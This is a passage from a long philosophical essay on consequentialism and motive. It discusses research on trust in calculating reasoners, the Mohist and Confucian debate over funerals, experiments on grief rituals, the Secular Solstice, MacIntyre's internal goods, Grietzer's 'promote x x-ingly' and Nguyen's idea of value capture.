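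That ranking seems right and reflects what Tom wants, but Maya can't use it to pick the better visit on Thursday afternoon. As Railton observes, it is easier to say "I'm sorry" than to say it and mean it. Even if she decides to go to the hospital, she can't make worry her motive on the spot, and if she tried to feel worried to get the higher score, she would again have the wrong motive. Over some years she might become a person who worries about her friends, as the tennis player came to love tennis. The model can therefore represent the motive and give her a reason to cultivate it, but it can't produce the motive in time for the visit.

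### How other people see someone who calculates

Psychologists have tested whether people trust those who reason as consequentialists. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett ran five studies using dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Participants read how another person had responded, then rated that person or played an economic game with them. They rated people who refused the sacrifice as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as social partners, and trusted them with more money.

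But consequentialists can differ from other people in two ways. They may be willing to harm one person to help many, and they may give strangers' welfare the same weight as their own family's. Everett, Nadira Faber and colleagues tested the two separately in *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), using four studies with 2,086 participants. Participants had less trust in people who were willing to harm, across a range of social roles. Impartial generosity had a weaker effect that depended on the role. Participants preferred a less impartial person as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader.

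Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young found a similar pattern in *What We Owe to Family* (2020). Participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, presumably because people expect relatives to help each other. When the person could help only one of the two, participants thought less of those who chose the stranger. This judgement reversed when the person held a role that required impartiality.

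In the largest study, *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett, Clara Colombatto and colleagues recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read about leaders who took different sides in pandemic dilemmas, such as whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, or whether to send medicine abroad if people there needed it more. Some rated how much they trusted the leader. Others voted on which leader should handle a donation to charity, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. On both measures, leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people to benefit a larger number, and gained trust when they endorsed helping people impartially.

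Simon Myers and Everett extended this work to advice in *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors* (2025), which reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. People trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI system than from a human, and they were especially wary of advisers of either kind who argued on utilitarian grounds. Even participants who agreed with the AI system's decision expected to disagree with the system more often in future than with a human adviser.

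Participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text, so these results do not show that people who calculate are actually less reliable. Most of the results also do not bear directly on Tom's complaint. In the sacrifice dilemmas, the two people being compared reached different verdicts, so participants may have distrusted the willingness to kill rather than the reasoning behind it. Maya, however, does the same thing as an ordinary friend, since both come to the hospital. Tetlock's hospital director is a closer match because he lost standing by hesitating even when he saved the boy.

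LessWrong commenters debating research of this kind objected that it measured a dislike of impartiality, and that a person's utility function can favour her friends and family as much as she likes. This is a fair reply to the findings about friends and spouses, but a weaker reply to the findings about harm, since someone can be devoted to her friends and still be willing to push a stranger off a bridge.

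### Loyalty among rationalists

In another LessWrong discussion, about whether people should criticize each other bluntly or gently, a commenter called personal loyalty one of the most important virtues and said that rationalists neglected it. He suspected they did so because loyalty is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, which he rejected partly for that reason. As he described it, loyal friends can criticize each other bluntly because neither expects to be abandoned, even when one thinks the other is badly wrong.

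The commenter's kind of loyalty had limits, but it took something serious to reach them. His examples were betrayal, deliberate malice and failing to help in a dark hour, all things one friend does to the other. His friends do not have to worry about the price of a well, as Linda might. He also accepted a consequence that many people would not, suggesting that anyone who would naturally report a friend to the police for murder had not yet understood him.

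Another participant asked how such loyalty comes to be warranted. He said that the people he was most loyal to had proved themselves under pressure and made some sacrifice in doing so. A third participant was surprised that the commenter valued loyalty but disliked rationalists doing things together as a community. He argued that shared rituals create emotional bonds, which in turn create loyalty, and that this is why fraternities have initiations.

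The commenter answered that nobody can "hack" their way to friendship. He said people can produce a feeling of loyalty that way, but the feeling may then stop them noticing that the loyalty is missing. He thought that the more organizations relied on such methods, the worse they did. None of the participants offered evidence beyond their own experience.

The tennis player's case suggests that the commenter was too pessimistic about deliberate effort, because people can set out to acquire a devotion and end up really having it. But the commenter was right that a feeling of closeness is poor evidence of what someone will do later. An initiation can show that a new member is willing to put up with something unpleasant to belong. Tom would learn more about Maya from her coming to the hospital on an evening when she had every excuse to stay at home.

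## Judging a ritual by its results

When a parent dies, the family in the mourning example gives up three months' work and a year's savings. Chinese thinkers argued about customs like this more than two thousand years ago, and one side proposed judging them by their results. *Do Not Serve the Dead as You Serve the Living* (Riegel, 2015) traces the dispute to Mozi, who lived in the fifth century BCE and attacked the rituals of the Ru, the scholars now called Confucians. The two schools kept arguing and trading insults long after his death.

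### Mozi's test

Supporters and opponents of lavish funerals both claimed to follow the ancient sage-kings. In *Simplicity in Funerals III*, a chapter of the *Mozi* available in English from the Chinese Text Project, Mozi suggests asking instead how such funerals affect a country. In his view, a good son tries to enrich his parents if they are poor, give them descendants if they have few, and restore order if the family is in confusion. A good ruler should do the same for his people. If lavish funerals increase wealth, population and order, they are right and the ruler should encourage them. If they don't, he should abolish them.

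A lord's burial required several coffins, embroidered shrouds, a massive mound, and enough jade, weapons and carriages to empty the treasury. Some rulers also had attendants killed to accompany them. A commoner's funeral could use up everything his family had. Mourning for a parent lasted three years, during which the mourner lived in a hut, slept with his head on a lump of earth, and ate so little that a high official was supposed to need help to stand. A man also had to mourn three years each for his ruler, his wife and his eldest son, and a year for each uncle and brother.

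Mozi thought these customs failed on all three counts. They buried wealth and kept farmers, weavers and officials from producing more, which he compared to "seeking a harvest by prohibiting farming". They reduced the population, because hungry mourners died of cold and disease, and husbands and wives slept apart. They led to disorder, because officials neglected their work, and people short of food and clothing turned on their relatives or became bandits.

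He proposed a coffin three inches thick and three shrouds, in a grave deep enough to contain the smell but not so deep as to reach water. Mourners could weep on the way to the grave and back, but should then return to work. They should still make sacrifices to express devotion to their parents. The sacrifices are an exception, because expressing devotion is not one of his three tests.

Mozi also considered why respectable people kept up these customs if the customs were so harmful. He answered that people mistake what is habitual for what is right. His example was a tribe that ate its first-born sons and believed this was good for their younger brothers. So mourners' approval of their own rite is weak evidence that it is the proper one.

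Mozi applied the same reasoning to music. He admits that bells and drums are delightful, but objects that rulers tax the people to pay for them and that concerts don't feed the hungry or clothe the cold. Elsewhere, he asks a Confucian why people make music, and the man answers that music is for the sake of music. Mozi replies that this is like saying a house is for the sake of a house, when its purpose is to keep out the cold and the heat. But the Chinese character for "music" also means "joy", so the Confucian's answer may have been better than Mozi allowed.

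### What the Confucians answered

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, told a story about how burial began. People once threw their dead parents into ditches. One day a man passed his parent's body, saw foxes and flies feeding on it, and broke into a sweat. He wasn't sweating for anyone else to see. He went home to fetch a basket and spade to bury the body. Mencius used the story to argue against one of Mozi's followers, who had given his own parents a lavish burial despite his school's teaching.

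The story explains why people bury their parents but not why they do it with elaborate rites, since a basket of earth would have been enough for the man at the ditch. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, addressed those rites more fully. He complained that Mozi was so blinded by usefulness that he did not understand *wen*, meaning cultivated form or culture.

Xunzi held that funerals give grief a form. In John Knoblock's translation in *Xunzi Excerpts*, mourners bury empty wine jugs, zithers with untuned strings, and a carriage without its horses. These objects make it look as if the dead person has only moved house, but also make it plain that nobody will use them. Both impressions deepen the mourners' grief, as Xunzi thought they were meant to. He added that children can bury a parent only once, so they have no second chance to show their respect.

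Xunzi also described how people buried a castrated criminal. The coffin was three inches thick, with three layers of grave cloth. Only the wife and children came. They wore their everyday clothes, buried him at night, and then went back to work as if there had been no funeral. Xunzi called this the ultimate disgrace. Mozi recommended the same coffin thickness and number of layers of cloth for everyone.

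Whether a thin coffin is a disgrace depends on what other families use. If everyone followed Mozi's rule, a thin coffin would single nobody out, but a family that followed the rule alone would bury its father like a criminal. Mozi's argument is therefore strongest as advice to a ruler who can change the custom for everyone, and Xunzi's is strongest for a family that has to live with the existing custom. If each family uses the model separately, each may rightly decide to pay for a lavish funeral, though all would prefer a cheaper custom.

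Xunzi considered the results of ritual, including the harm it could do. He called it "delusion" to deprive the living to supply the dead, and "predation" to kill people to accompany the dead. He thought ancient kings had established ritual to limit people's desires, because otherwise people would fight over goods and end up poor. He also thought people needed ritual to express their longing for the dead, which can overcome them even in cheerful company.

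But Xunzi denied that rites produce the results they seem to aim at. He wrote that if people pray for rain and it rains, it would have rained anyway, and that they pray to mark the occasion. Hubert Seiwert, in *Xunzi* (2025), explains that Xunzi did not believe in spirits, whereas Mozi believed in a Heaven that responds to offerings. In the sacrifices Xunzi describes, the host presents each dish "as though someone were really going to taste" it, and after the guests have gone, he weeps as though someone had really left with them.

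### A list for the family

The family can use this dispute to examine its own rite. It can list the rite's costs, its measurable effects, and the purpose the mourners give for it, then ask which of these the model can score.

| Item | Can the model score it? |
|---|---|
| Cost: a year's savings and three months' pay | Yes, in money |
| Effect: how the children feel a year later | Yes, if someone compares them with similar families who held a simple funeral |
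| Effect: whether relatives help one another afterwards | Yes, in the same way, but it could take many years |
| Purpose: giving grief a form | Partly, because a questionnaire can record how much people grieve but not whether they have expressed it well |
| Purpose: paying what they owe the dead | Only after someone decides how much the debt should count |
| Purpose: "this is how one mourns a parent" | There is no separate result to score |

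The easiest effect to measure may not be the one the mourners want. A psychologist would probably count the rite as a success if the children grieved less. But the mourners Xunzi describes buried untuned zithers to feel their grief more fully, so a low score for grief could mean the rite had failed.

### Experiments on grief

*Rituals Alleviate Grieving for Loved Ones, Lovers, and Lotteries* (Norton and Gino, 2014) reports three experiments on whether rituals reduce grief. Norton and Gino first asked 76 people to describe a ritual they had used to cope with a death or the end of a relationship. One person washed a dead man's car every week, as the man himself had done. Only 10 per cent of the rituals took place in public and 5 per cent involved other people, so most had little in common with a funeral.

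In the first experiment, 247 people wrote about a death or a lost relationship, and some also described a ritual they had performed afterwards. Those who described a ritual reported slightly less grief, 2.12 against 2.37 on a five-point scale. They also remembered feeling less out of control at the time.

The second experiment created a loss in the laboratory. The 109 participants came in groups and wrote about how they would spend $200, then watched one person in their group win it and leave. The losers drew how they felt. Some then performed a ritual in which they sprinkled salt on the drawing, tore it up and counted to ten five times. Grief about losing averaged 2.95 on a seven-point scale among those who performed the ritual, compared with 4.07 among the other losers.

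The third experiment, with 172 people, tested whether knowing about rituals was enough. Participants who only read that people often perform rituals after a loss averaged 3.66, and those who sat in silence averaged 3.54. Those who performed the salt ritual averaged 2.72.

Norton and Gino conclude that rituals help by restoring a feeling of control. In the second experiment, people who believed in rituals did not benefit noticeably more than people who didn't believe in them. That matters for anyone designing a rite, but the comparison included only about a hundred people and relied on one question about belief, so it could easily have missed a difference.

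The family can learn little from these experiments about three months of mourning. Disappointment over a lottery is very different from grief for a parent, and the only experiment about real deaths had people recall a ritual rather than perform one. Tearing up the drawing may also have helped because it destroyed a symbol of the loss, as Norton and Gino acknowledge. Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after its investigators concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, though she denies it.

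### What communes demanded

Some effects of a rite appear only in a group and over years. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected historical records on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, including the rituals and restrictions each imposed on its members. Commune members share what they produce, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, demanding rites reduce this problem because someone who only wants to live off others' work will not put up with years of fasting and plain dress. If the theory is right, communes that demanded more of their members should have lasted longer.

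The results only partly supported the theory. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but secular communes gained no such advantage from strict rules. This gives some support to the LessWrong commenter who doubted that groups could manufacture loyalty through initiations.

The study was not an experiment, so the rules may not explain why the stricter religious communes survived. Stricter communes may have attracted more devoted people, or communes that lasted may have had more time to add rules. A commune can also survive for decades while making its members miserable.

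Still, the theory raises a problem for the family's list, which counts three months without pay only as a cost. Suppose the children replace the rite with a weekend gathering. They save nearly all the money, but a weekend away from work shows the relatives very little about who would give something up for the family. If the rite is useful because it requires sacrifice, a modeller who looks for a cheaper way to get the same benefits may lose those benefits.

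### A holiday built on purpose

In December 2011 Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left the Catholic Church, gathered 19 friends in a New York apartment full of oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers to try out a new holiday. The holiday, called the Secular Solstice, has since spread to several countries and become the rationalists' main annual festival. People sing and listen to speeches as the organisers slowly dim the lights, then bring them up again.

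Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes the December 2025 event in Berkeley, which drew nearly 500 people and had a live band and a choir of 28. The theme was the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, and Arnold told the audience he did not think they were going to make it. In feedback, a small minority said they felt alienated or annoyed, while many others found the evening moving or even healing. Arnold thought the theme was important to do once but would be unhealthy to repeat every year.

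The holiday's organisers asked in *What is Solstice 2024* whether people can create the emotional weight of a religious festival without a long tradition and without making things up, and answered, "Empirically, yes." The feedback from Berkeley supports that answer, at least for people who already share the outlook and choose to come.

A Christian who works at an AI safety office attended an earlier Berkeley Solstice out of curiosity in December 2023 and criticised it in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*. The speakers treated the danger from AI as common knowledge instead of arguing that it was real, and the writer thought an audience could absorb a belief this way without examining it. The writer also noticed that the event borrowed the form of a Protestant service while several of its songs mocked religion.

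In one reply, someone who had organised Solstices in Boston agreed that the Christian did not belong at Solstice. The organiser wrote that the holiday presupposes a worldview, and that its emotional centre is the thought that nobody will step in to save humanity. On this view, an event that welcomed everyone would lose its purpose. The organisers of the Berkeley event had still made some changes, such as dropping a false claim that the Church tortured Galileo.

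Arnold accepts part of the criticism. In *Rational Ritual* (2017), a series of posts under his username, Raemon, he warns that ritual can reinforce beliefs if people use it carelessly. This harm would be hard to measure, because someone who came away with an unexamined belief would probably list it on the feedback form as something they had learned.

### A day of rest

Rationalists have also discussed whether to revive a weekly day of rest. Ben Hoffman, who posts on LessWrong as Benquo, grew up in a liberal Jewish family and thought the rules of the Sabbath were silly. In *Sabbath hard and go home*, he describes a camping trip on which he forgot his spare battery and kept his phone mostly off. He soon began thinking about problems that had been too overwhelming to face, and wished he had done this years before. If he had kept the Sabbath, he would have had the chance within a week. He now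 thinks something like the traditional Sabbath protects leisure that city life and technology would otherwise destroy.

Someone who used the model every Friday might never get that protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day of rest is worth 5 and a day's work is worth 3 in an ordinary week but 7 before a deadline. If every week brings a deadline, she will work every Saturday. Each decision may look reasonable, even if she would be better off after a year of resting every week. A fixed rule helps because it removes the weekly decision, much as a promise would have removed Abe's decision about the van. It helps more if her colleagues also keep it, because then nobody expects an answer on Saturday.

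According to the Jewish Review of Books' *Old-New Sabbath*, the writer Judith Shulevitz wanted a day that was "religiously disciplined" without having to be religious. She tried to keep a day of rest without cutting herself off from the world, found it complicated, and concluded that secular versions of the Sabbath have real limitations, according to Christianity Today's *How Shall We Then Rest?* (2010). Someone who rests because God commanded it has the same reason to stop in a busy week as in a quiet one, but a person who rests because it usually does her good can wonder each Friday whether this week is an exception.

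### Borrowing from the past

People who want a new ritual can invent one or adapt an old one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, defends borrowing from the past in *Fake Tradition Is Traditional*. When people say they like some feature of the past, others often object that the past wasn't like that. He compares this objection to telling someone who likes Indian food that most people in India can't afford it. The person just likes paneer tikka, and "Indian food" is a convenient name for it.

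Historians have found many traditions that are newer than they look. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, is the best-known collection of examples and includes the story of the Highland clan tartans. These cases show that people can come to love a custom that isn't ancient, although many of the people who loved these customs believed they were ancient.

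Secular congregations are a better test, because their members know that the services are new. In *Clarification On "Fake Tradition Is Traditional"* (2024), Alexander points out that atheists in the 2010s tried to reproduce the benefits of church without the religion, and that most of these attempts failed. The best known, the Sunday Assembly, survives but doesn't seem very successful to him. He takes this as evidence against making up practices with no link to the past.

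The Assembly may have failed to grow because it asked too little of its members, though its lack of a past is also a possible explanation. Asking too little would fit the findings about religious communes. One of the Assembly's principles is that it won't tell people how to live, and Alexander joked in *There Are Rules Here* that he found it hard to picture its rules on stone tablets. First Things' *Low Church Atheism* complains that its leaders offered pop songs and guest talks but never tried to build lasting rituals and texts. In *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025*, the host of a twelve-person Solstice reports that he demanded unusual effort from his guests and that it was the best Solstice he had hosted, though he knew most of the guests well.

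Jeff Kaufman prefers to let old holidays change gradually. In *Big Community Solstice*, he observes that people had feasts, gifts and decorated trees before they became Christians, then kept these customs and gave them a Christian meaning. He thinks a family that finds Christmas too religious would do better to shift its meaning again than to start a rival holiday. Adapting Christmas keeps the shared memories, which a designer can't supply. In *Secular Solstice*, a secular Jewish friend of Arnold's makes a similar point about Friday nights. People in America, Britain, Japan and South Africa say the same greeting over the same bread and wine, and she thinks no new rite can match this for decades or centuries.

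### Knowing what a rite is for

Xunzi thought that educated people could take part in a rite while knowing that kings had designed it and that no spirit would taste the food. He wrote that ordinary people believed the same sacrifices served ghosts. He doesn't explain whether the rites would have survived if everyone had thought as he did.

Some benefits of a ritual don't seem to depend on people being unaware of its origin or purpose. People at the Solstice know who wrote the songs, and many are moved anyway. Three months of mourning is still a sacrifice when everyone knows what it is for, so it could still show the relatives whom they can rely on. But people have to be willing to make that sacrifice, and those who value a rite only for its effects have a reason to look for an easier way to get them.

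Suppose the eldest daughter reads Norton and Gino and decides that her family's rite is a way to regain a feeling of control. She could then draw a picture, sprinkle it with salt, tear it up and return to work the next morning. If the experiments are right, she might feel better. Her brother thinks he owes their father three months, so he would not see tearing up a drawing as a quicker way to meet that obligation.

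## Activities whose point lies in doing them well

The brother in the mourning family would not accept a torn-up drawing in place of three months' mourning, because he isn't mourning to produce some other result. Less solemn activities can be like this too. Someone who loves chess wants to win, but a win she got by moving a piece while her opponent was out of the room would be worth nothing to her. A modeller who wants to score such an activity has to separate its result from the means of reaching it, which is hard to do for chess or friendship.

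### Moves that need rules

Rawls gave one reason for the difficulty. People can throw a ball or swing a piece of wood anywhere, but they can steal a base or strike out only in a game of baseball. A batter therefore can't treat the three-strike rule as a guide to what is usually best. If he said that four strikes would be best on the whole this time, it would be kindest to assume he was joking.

Rawls thought promising works the same way, but one person among many can still make promises while deciding whether to keep each one by its results. If Abe tells Dora she can have the van and privately plans to recalculate on Saturday, he has still promised, because she understands his words by the usual rules and can hold him to them. Promises would disappear only if everybody openly recalculated.

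Rawls considered a similar change to punishment. Critics had objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to deter a wave of crimes. Rawls described an institution that would give officials this power, which he called "telishment". Senior judges could arrange a false trial whenever they thought society would benefit. People would not know whether a convicted man was guilty, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether they would be next. Rawls compared this to a price system in which prices change at random and buyers learn the price after agreeing to pay. Telishment would probably have worse results than punishment, even though officials would order each false trial because they expected it to benefit society.

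Rawls's argument covers only part of life. He suspected that practices define relatively few moral acts, and Maya can sit beside Tom's bed whether or not friendship has rules. A consequentialist can also accept his argument and still treat the whole practice of promising as a means to good outcomes.

### Playing for candy

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), looked for an activity's purpose within the activity itself. He imagined teaching chess to a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible.

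As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. Suppose the child would win one honest game in four and could always cheat without getting caught. An honest game would bring in 50 + (0.25 × 50) = 62.5 cents' worth of candy on average, and cheating would bring in 100. But the child may come to enjoy the tactical awareness and strategic imagination that chess develops, and cheating then spoils what the child wants from the game.

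MacIntyre called such rewards internal goods, because people can get them only by taking part in the practice according to its standards. Candy, money, status and power are external goods, which happen to come with a practice but which people can also get in other ways. Internal goods need not be experiences. The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) gives MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, where they include excellent portraits as well as the life of a painter.

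The model can represent this distinction. An outcome in the broad sense includes how the child won, so a modeller can add 100 points for an honest, well-played game, and playing honestly then scores 162.5 against 100 for cheating. It is harder to explain where the added points come from. At the first lesson, the child had no idea what a good game was like and could have assigned points only to the candy. On that scoring, a child who could get candy more easily elsewhere would never have started playing.

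### Promoting mathematics by doing it

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) extends MacIntyre's idea to rational action in general. The essay is mainly about how AI systems should reason, but much of it concerns people. Grietzer claims that rational people take part in practices rather than directing their actions at final goals, and that they follow the formula "promote x x-ingly". For example, they promote friendship by being good friends, and mathematics by doing good mathematics.

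Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities that make mathematics good, such as elegance, rigour and clarity, and observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to more work with the others. He adds that the best work belongs to a larger story, building on earlier results and opening the way to new ones. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician who accepts this is trying to do excellent work today or to maximize the amount of excellent work in future. He thinks it usually makes no practical difference, because the most excellent mathematics she could do now is also roughly the mathematics that will lead to the most excellence later.

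The restriction to mathematical acts matters because she might do more for the subject's future by bribing a minister to fund it. Grietzer defends the restriction with an example from science. Citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, he argues that a community of scientists who each tried to maximize truth would predictably spread what they believed through fraud, threats and slander rather than by publishing their evidence. A scientist who fakes a result to support a theory she sincerely believes takes away her colleagues' chance to reject it if she is wrong, which honest work would have given them. A consequentialist can accept this as a reason for scientists to follow the rules of science, much as Railton's Juan had a reason not to calculate consequences in his marriage.

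Grietzer admits that doing excellent mathematics can conflict with promoting mathematics. He imagines a billionaire who promises $100 billion to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Long division isn't excellent mathematics, but most people who love the subject would want Lurie to do it, because their devotion to mathematics includes some concern for how much of it there will be.

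### How a list of values gets shorter

People often discover that something they value for itself is also useful. In Grietzer's example, someone who values freedom learns that free people also tend to live longer, in greater comfort and better psychological health. Grietzer thinks a consequentialist will usually find this coincidence suspicious, because counting freedom as well as the health and comfort it brings looks to her like counting the same benefits twice. She therefore treats freedom only as a means, and explains her attachment to it as a useful rule of thumb.

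Each demotion seems reasonable, but they add up. Suppose Maya begins with five things she values for themselves: honesty, friendship, knowledge, health and enjoyment.

| What Maya learns | What she demotes | What she still values for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty helps friendships last | Honesty | Friendship, knowledge, health, enjoyment |
| People with close friends tend to be healthier | Friendship | Knowledge, health, enjoyment |
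| Knowledge helps people stay well | Knowledge | Health, enjoyment |
| Healthy people enjoy more of life | Health | Enjoyment |

She then learns that people who enjoy life take better care of their health. By the same rule, she should demote enjoyment to a means too, which would leave her with five means and no end. She has to exempt something from the rule, but she can't choose it by its usefulness, because everything on the list was useful.

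The shorter list also changes what she should do. If an exercise class did as much for her health and enjoyment as Tom does, and took less time, she would have a reason to replace him with the class.

Grietzer concedes that nothing in the definition of consequentialism requires these demotions. He calls them a strong tendency in academic and rationalist writing, though he doesn't cite examples. A short list is attractive partly because it makes calculation easier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Sidgwick argued that only pleasure could be an ultimate good, partly because a theory with several such goods would lack a way to weigh them. Moore replied that philosophers should not seek unity and system at the expense of truth.

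Before treating something as only a means, a careful consequentialist can also test whether she values it for itself. She can imagine a friendship that did nothing for her health, for example, and ask whether she would still want it. Moore used a similar test for beauty, asking whether a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one if neither had any minds in it. Grietzer thinks defending a value this way has a drawback, because a value separated from all its benefits can look dogmatic and irrelevant. Defenders of quantum physics usually mention the technology it has led to, but they don't mean that technology is all that makes physics worthwhile.

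### What mutual support can show

Grietzer draws the opposite conclusion from the same discovery. He thinks that if honesty, friendship and knowledge promote one another, this is evidence that Maya was right to care about them. In his view, the physicists who mention technology are showing that their subject belongs to a flourishing whole.

Moore had raised a difficulty for this inference more than a century earlier, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He used the fable of the belly and the other parts of the body, which keep one another alive, to point out that when two things depend on each other, one, both or neither may be good in itself.

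Grietzer can answer that he starts with things that already seem valuable. Mutual support would then be like agreement between witnesses, which makes a detective more confident in each of them. But witnesses can also agree because they have made the same mistake. In a family with a long-running feud, courage in revenge, loyalty to the dead and contempt for the courts may strengthen one another, and may all seem admirable to people who grew up with them. Grietzer allows that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread. Mutual support is better evidence that a practice will last than that it should. So learning that friendship was good for her health gave Maya only a weak reason to keep it on her list, and no reason to remove it.

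Mutual support can still make it easier to live with several values. *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* discusses how altruistic ends can seem to require a person to sacrifice all her others. It compares her to someone who must choose between finding food and building a shelter until she joins a tribe, where the food she finds gives another member the strength to build. As a remedy, the paper suggests a community in which altruism and the rest of life support each other.

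### Scoring the activity itself

A modeller can avoid demoting the activity by giving it its own score. In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka argues that the goal of a game is trivial and that all the game's value lies in the process, partly because success is difficult. On this account, a modeller would give a golfer a high score for getting the ball into the hole by a fine shot, but nothing for the ball being there.

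Moore's account of organic wholes helps a consequentialist model capture friendship. He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If two things are worth a and b separately, and together form a whole with an extra value c, the total is a + b + c. Suppose Maya's affection for Tom is worth 3 on its own, and Tom's pleasure in an evening's company is worth 2. If a volunteer keeps Tom company in the hospital while Maya thinks of him fondly at home, the total is 5. If Maya visits him out of affection and he enjoys the evening with her, the whole might add another 10, for a total of 15.

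Moore also distinguished a part from a means. The bus that takes Maya to the hospital is a means, and if she could get there without it, nothing good in itself would be lost. Her affection is a part of the good, so the same good could not exist without it. De Font-Reaulx's causal arrows couldn't represent this relation of part to whole.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle of organic wholes. Moore's use of the principle also left out much of what people do together. He valued admiring beauty but saw no separate worth in creating it, and he thought of love mainly as admiring another person's good qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this implies Maya should trade Tom for anyone with slightly better qualities. A modeller could keep Moore's structure and add active help and a special concern for Tom.

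With scores like these, the model can rank an honest game above a crooked one and Maya's visit above the volunteer's. But someone who understands friendship still has to supply the 10. Tao thinks that what counts as good work in mathematics depends on the state of the field and needs continual debate, so judgements of it would also keep changing.

Adding up the scores is also a problem. Grietzer asks whether someone who considers Aristotle's achievements the greatest in philosophy should want to fill the universe with independent repetitions of ancient Greek thought. If not, she must decide how much less the copies count, or whether longer traditions count for more. He thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A working philosopher can ignore the question, since she only needs to compare the ways her own work might affect philosophy. But a foundation choosing between a chess club and a mathematics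 department has to compare practices. For such decisions, Grietzer mostly lists adverbs describing how to choose, including "carefully", "kindly" and "honestly".

He is more exact about how someone committed to a quality such as honesty should choose. His rule adds two scores:

Score(act) = f(honesty of this act) + g(expected honesty of the person's later acts)

Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose an answer can score up to 10 for its own honesty and up to 4 on g, for the honesty it leads to later. A lie that scores 1 for its own honesty can then total at most 5, however much honesty it leads to later, so a truthful answer that scores 9 always beats it. A slightly less frank answer could still score higher than a franker one if it did much more for future honesty, for example with 8 + 3 = 11 against 9 + 1 = 10.

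Grietzer suggests that a third score could cover other people's acts. In Abe's ranking, preventing four breaches by other people outweighed his promise to Dora. Giving the third score a low enough limit would solve this problem, because no number of prevented breaches could then outweigh his promise. But once the score got close to its limit, a thousand more broken promises would make almost no difference.

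This rule is a way of scoring acts by utility. Grietzer accepts that a utility function can represent the kind of reasoning he defends, though he thinks the function would look unnatural. He objects instead to an agent who scores the future almost without regard to whether she performs the act herself. That objection doesn't apply to a model that scores outcomes in the broad sense and gives enough weight to how people act.

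### When a score replaces the aim

People who score an activity may begin to care about the score instead. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

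He calls this value capture. It happens when a person or group with rich or still unformed values adopts a simplified version of them from outside and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. This is almost the reverse of what happens to MacIntyre's child, who began playing chess for candy and came to care about the game.

Nguyen's best-documented example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Engines of Anxiety*. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers, doing research or serving local communities. Applicants read about these missions, visited the schools and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. The rankings depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools that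 kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most eventually gave up the mission. Most applicants came to treat the highest-ranked school that would take them as the best one for them.

Nguyen notes that administrators may have given in to pressure while keeping their old values. The case for value capture therefore rests on the applicants. Some of them had a practical reason to follow the rankings, because employers followed them too, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake. Their evidence came from online discussions, however, and participants in those may be more interested in rankings than other applicants are.

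A more carefully designed ranking might not help much, because institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter, in which people in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up, but he can't tell from the total how many families the land will feed.

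Maya's table is not value capture, because she chose the scores herself and can change them. Nguyen does not object to a simple measure if its user checks whether it helps. A person can count steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better and stop counting if she doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead and enjoyed himself. But he has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realized years later that they had forgotten that aim.

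The same could happen to Maya if the hospital gave visitors an app that awarded a point for each visit. At first the app might only remind her to go. If she later began stopping by for five minutes on her way home to keep up her total, Tom would probably notice the change before she did.

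## Finding the values that explicit reasoning leaves out

Tom might sense that Maya's visits had changed without being able to say how. Maya may also know more about their friendship than she can put into words, so when she scores an evening with him in her table, the score may leave out whatever makes her uneasy about leaving him alone. Research on how brains assign value offers one account of what such a table leaves out.

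### Three ways to value an act

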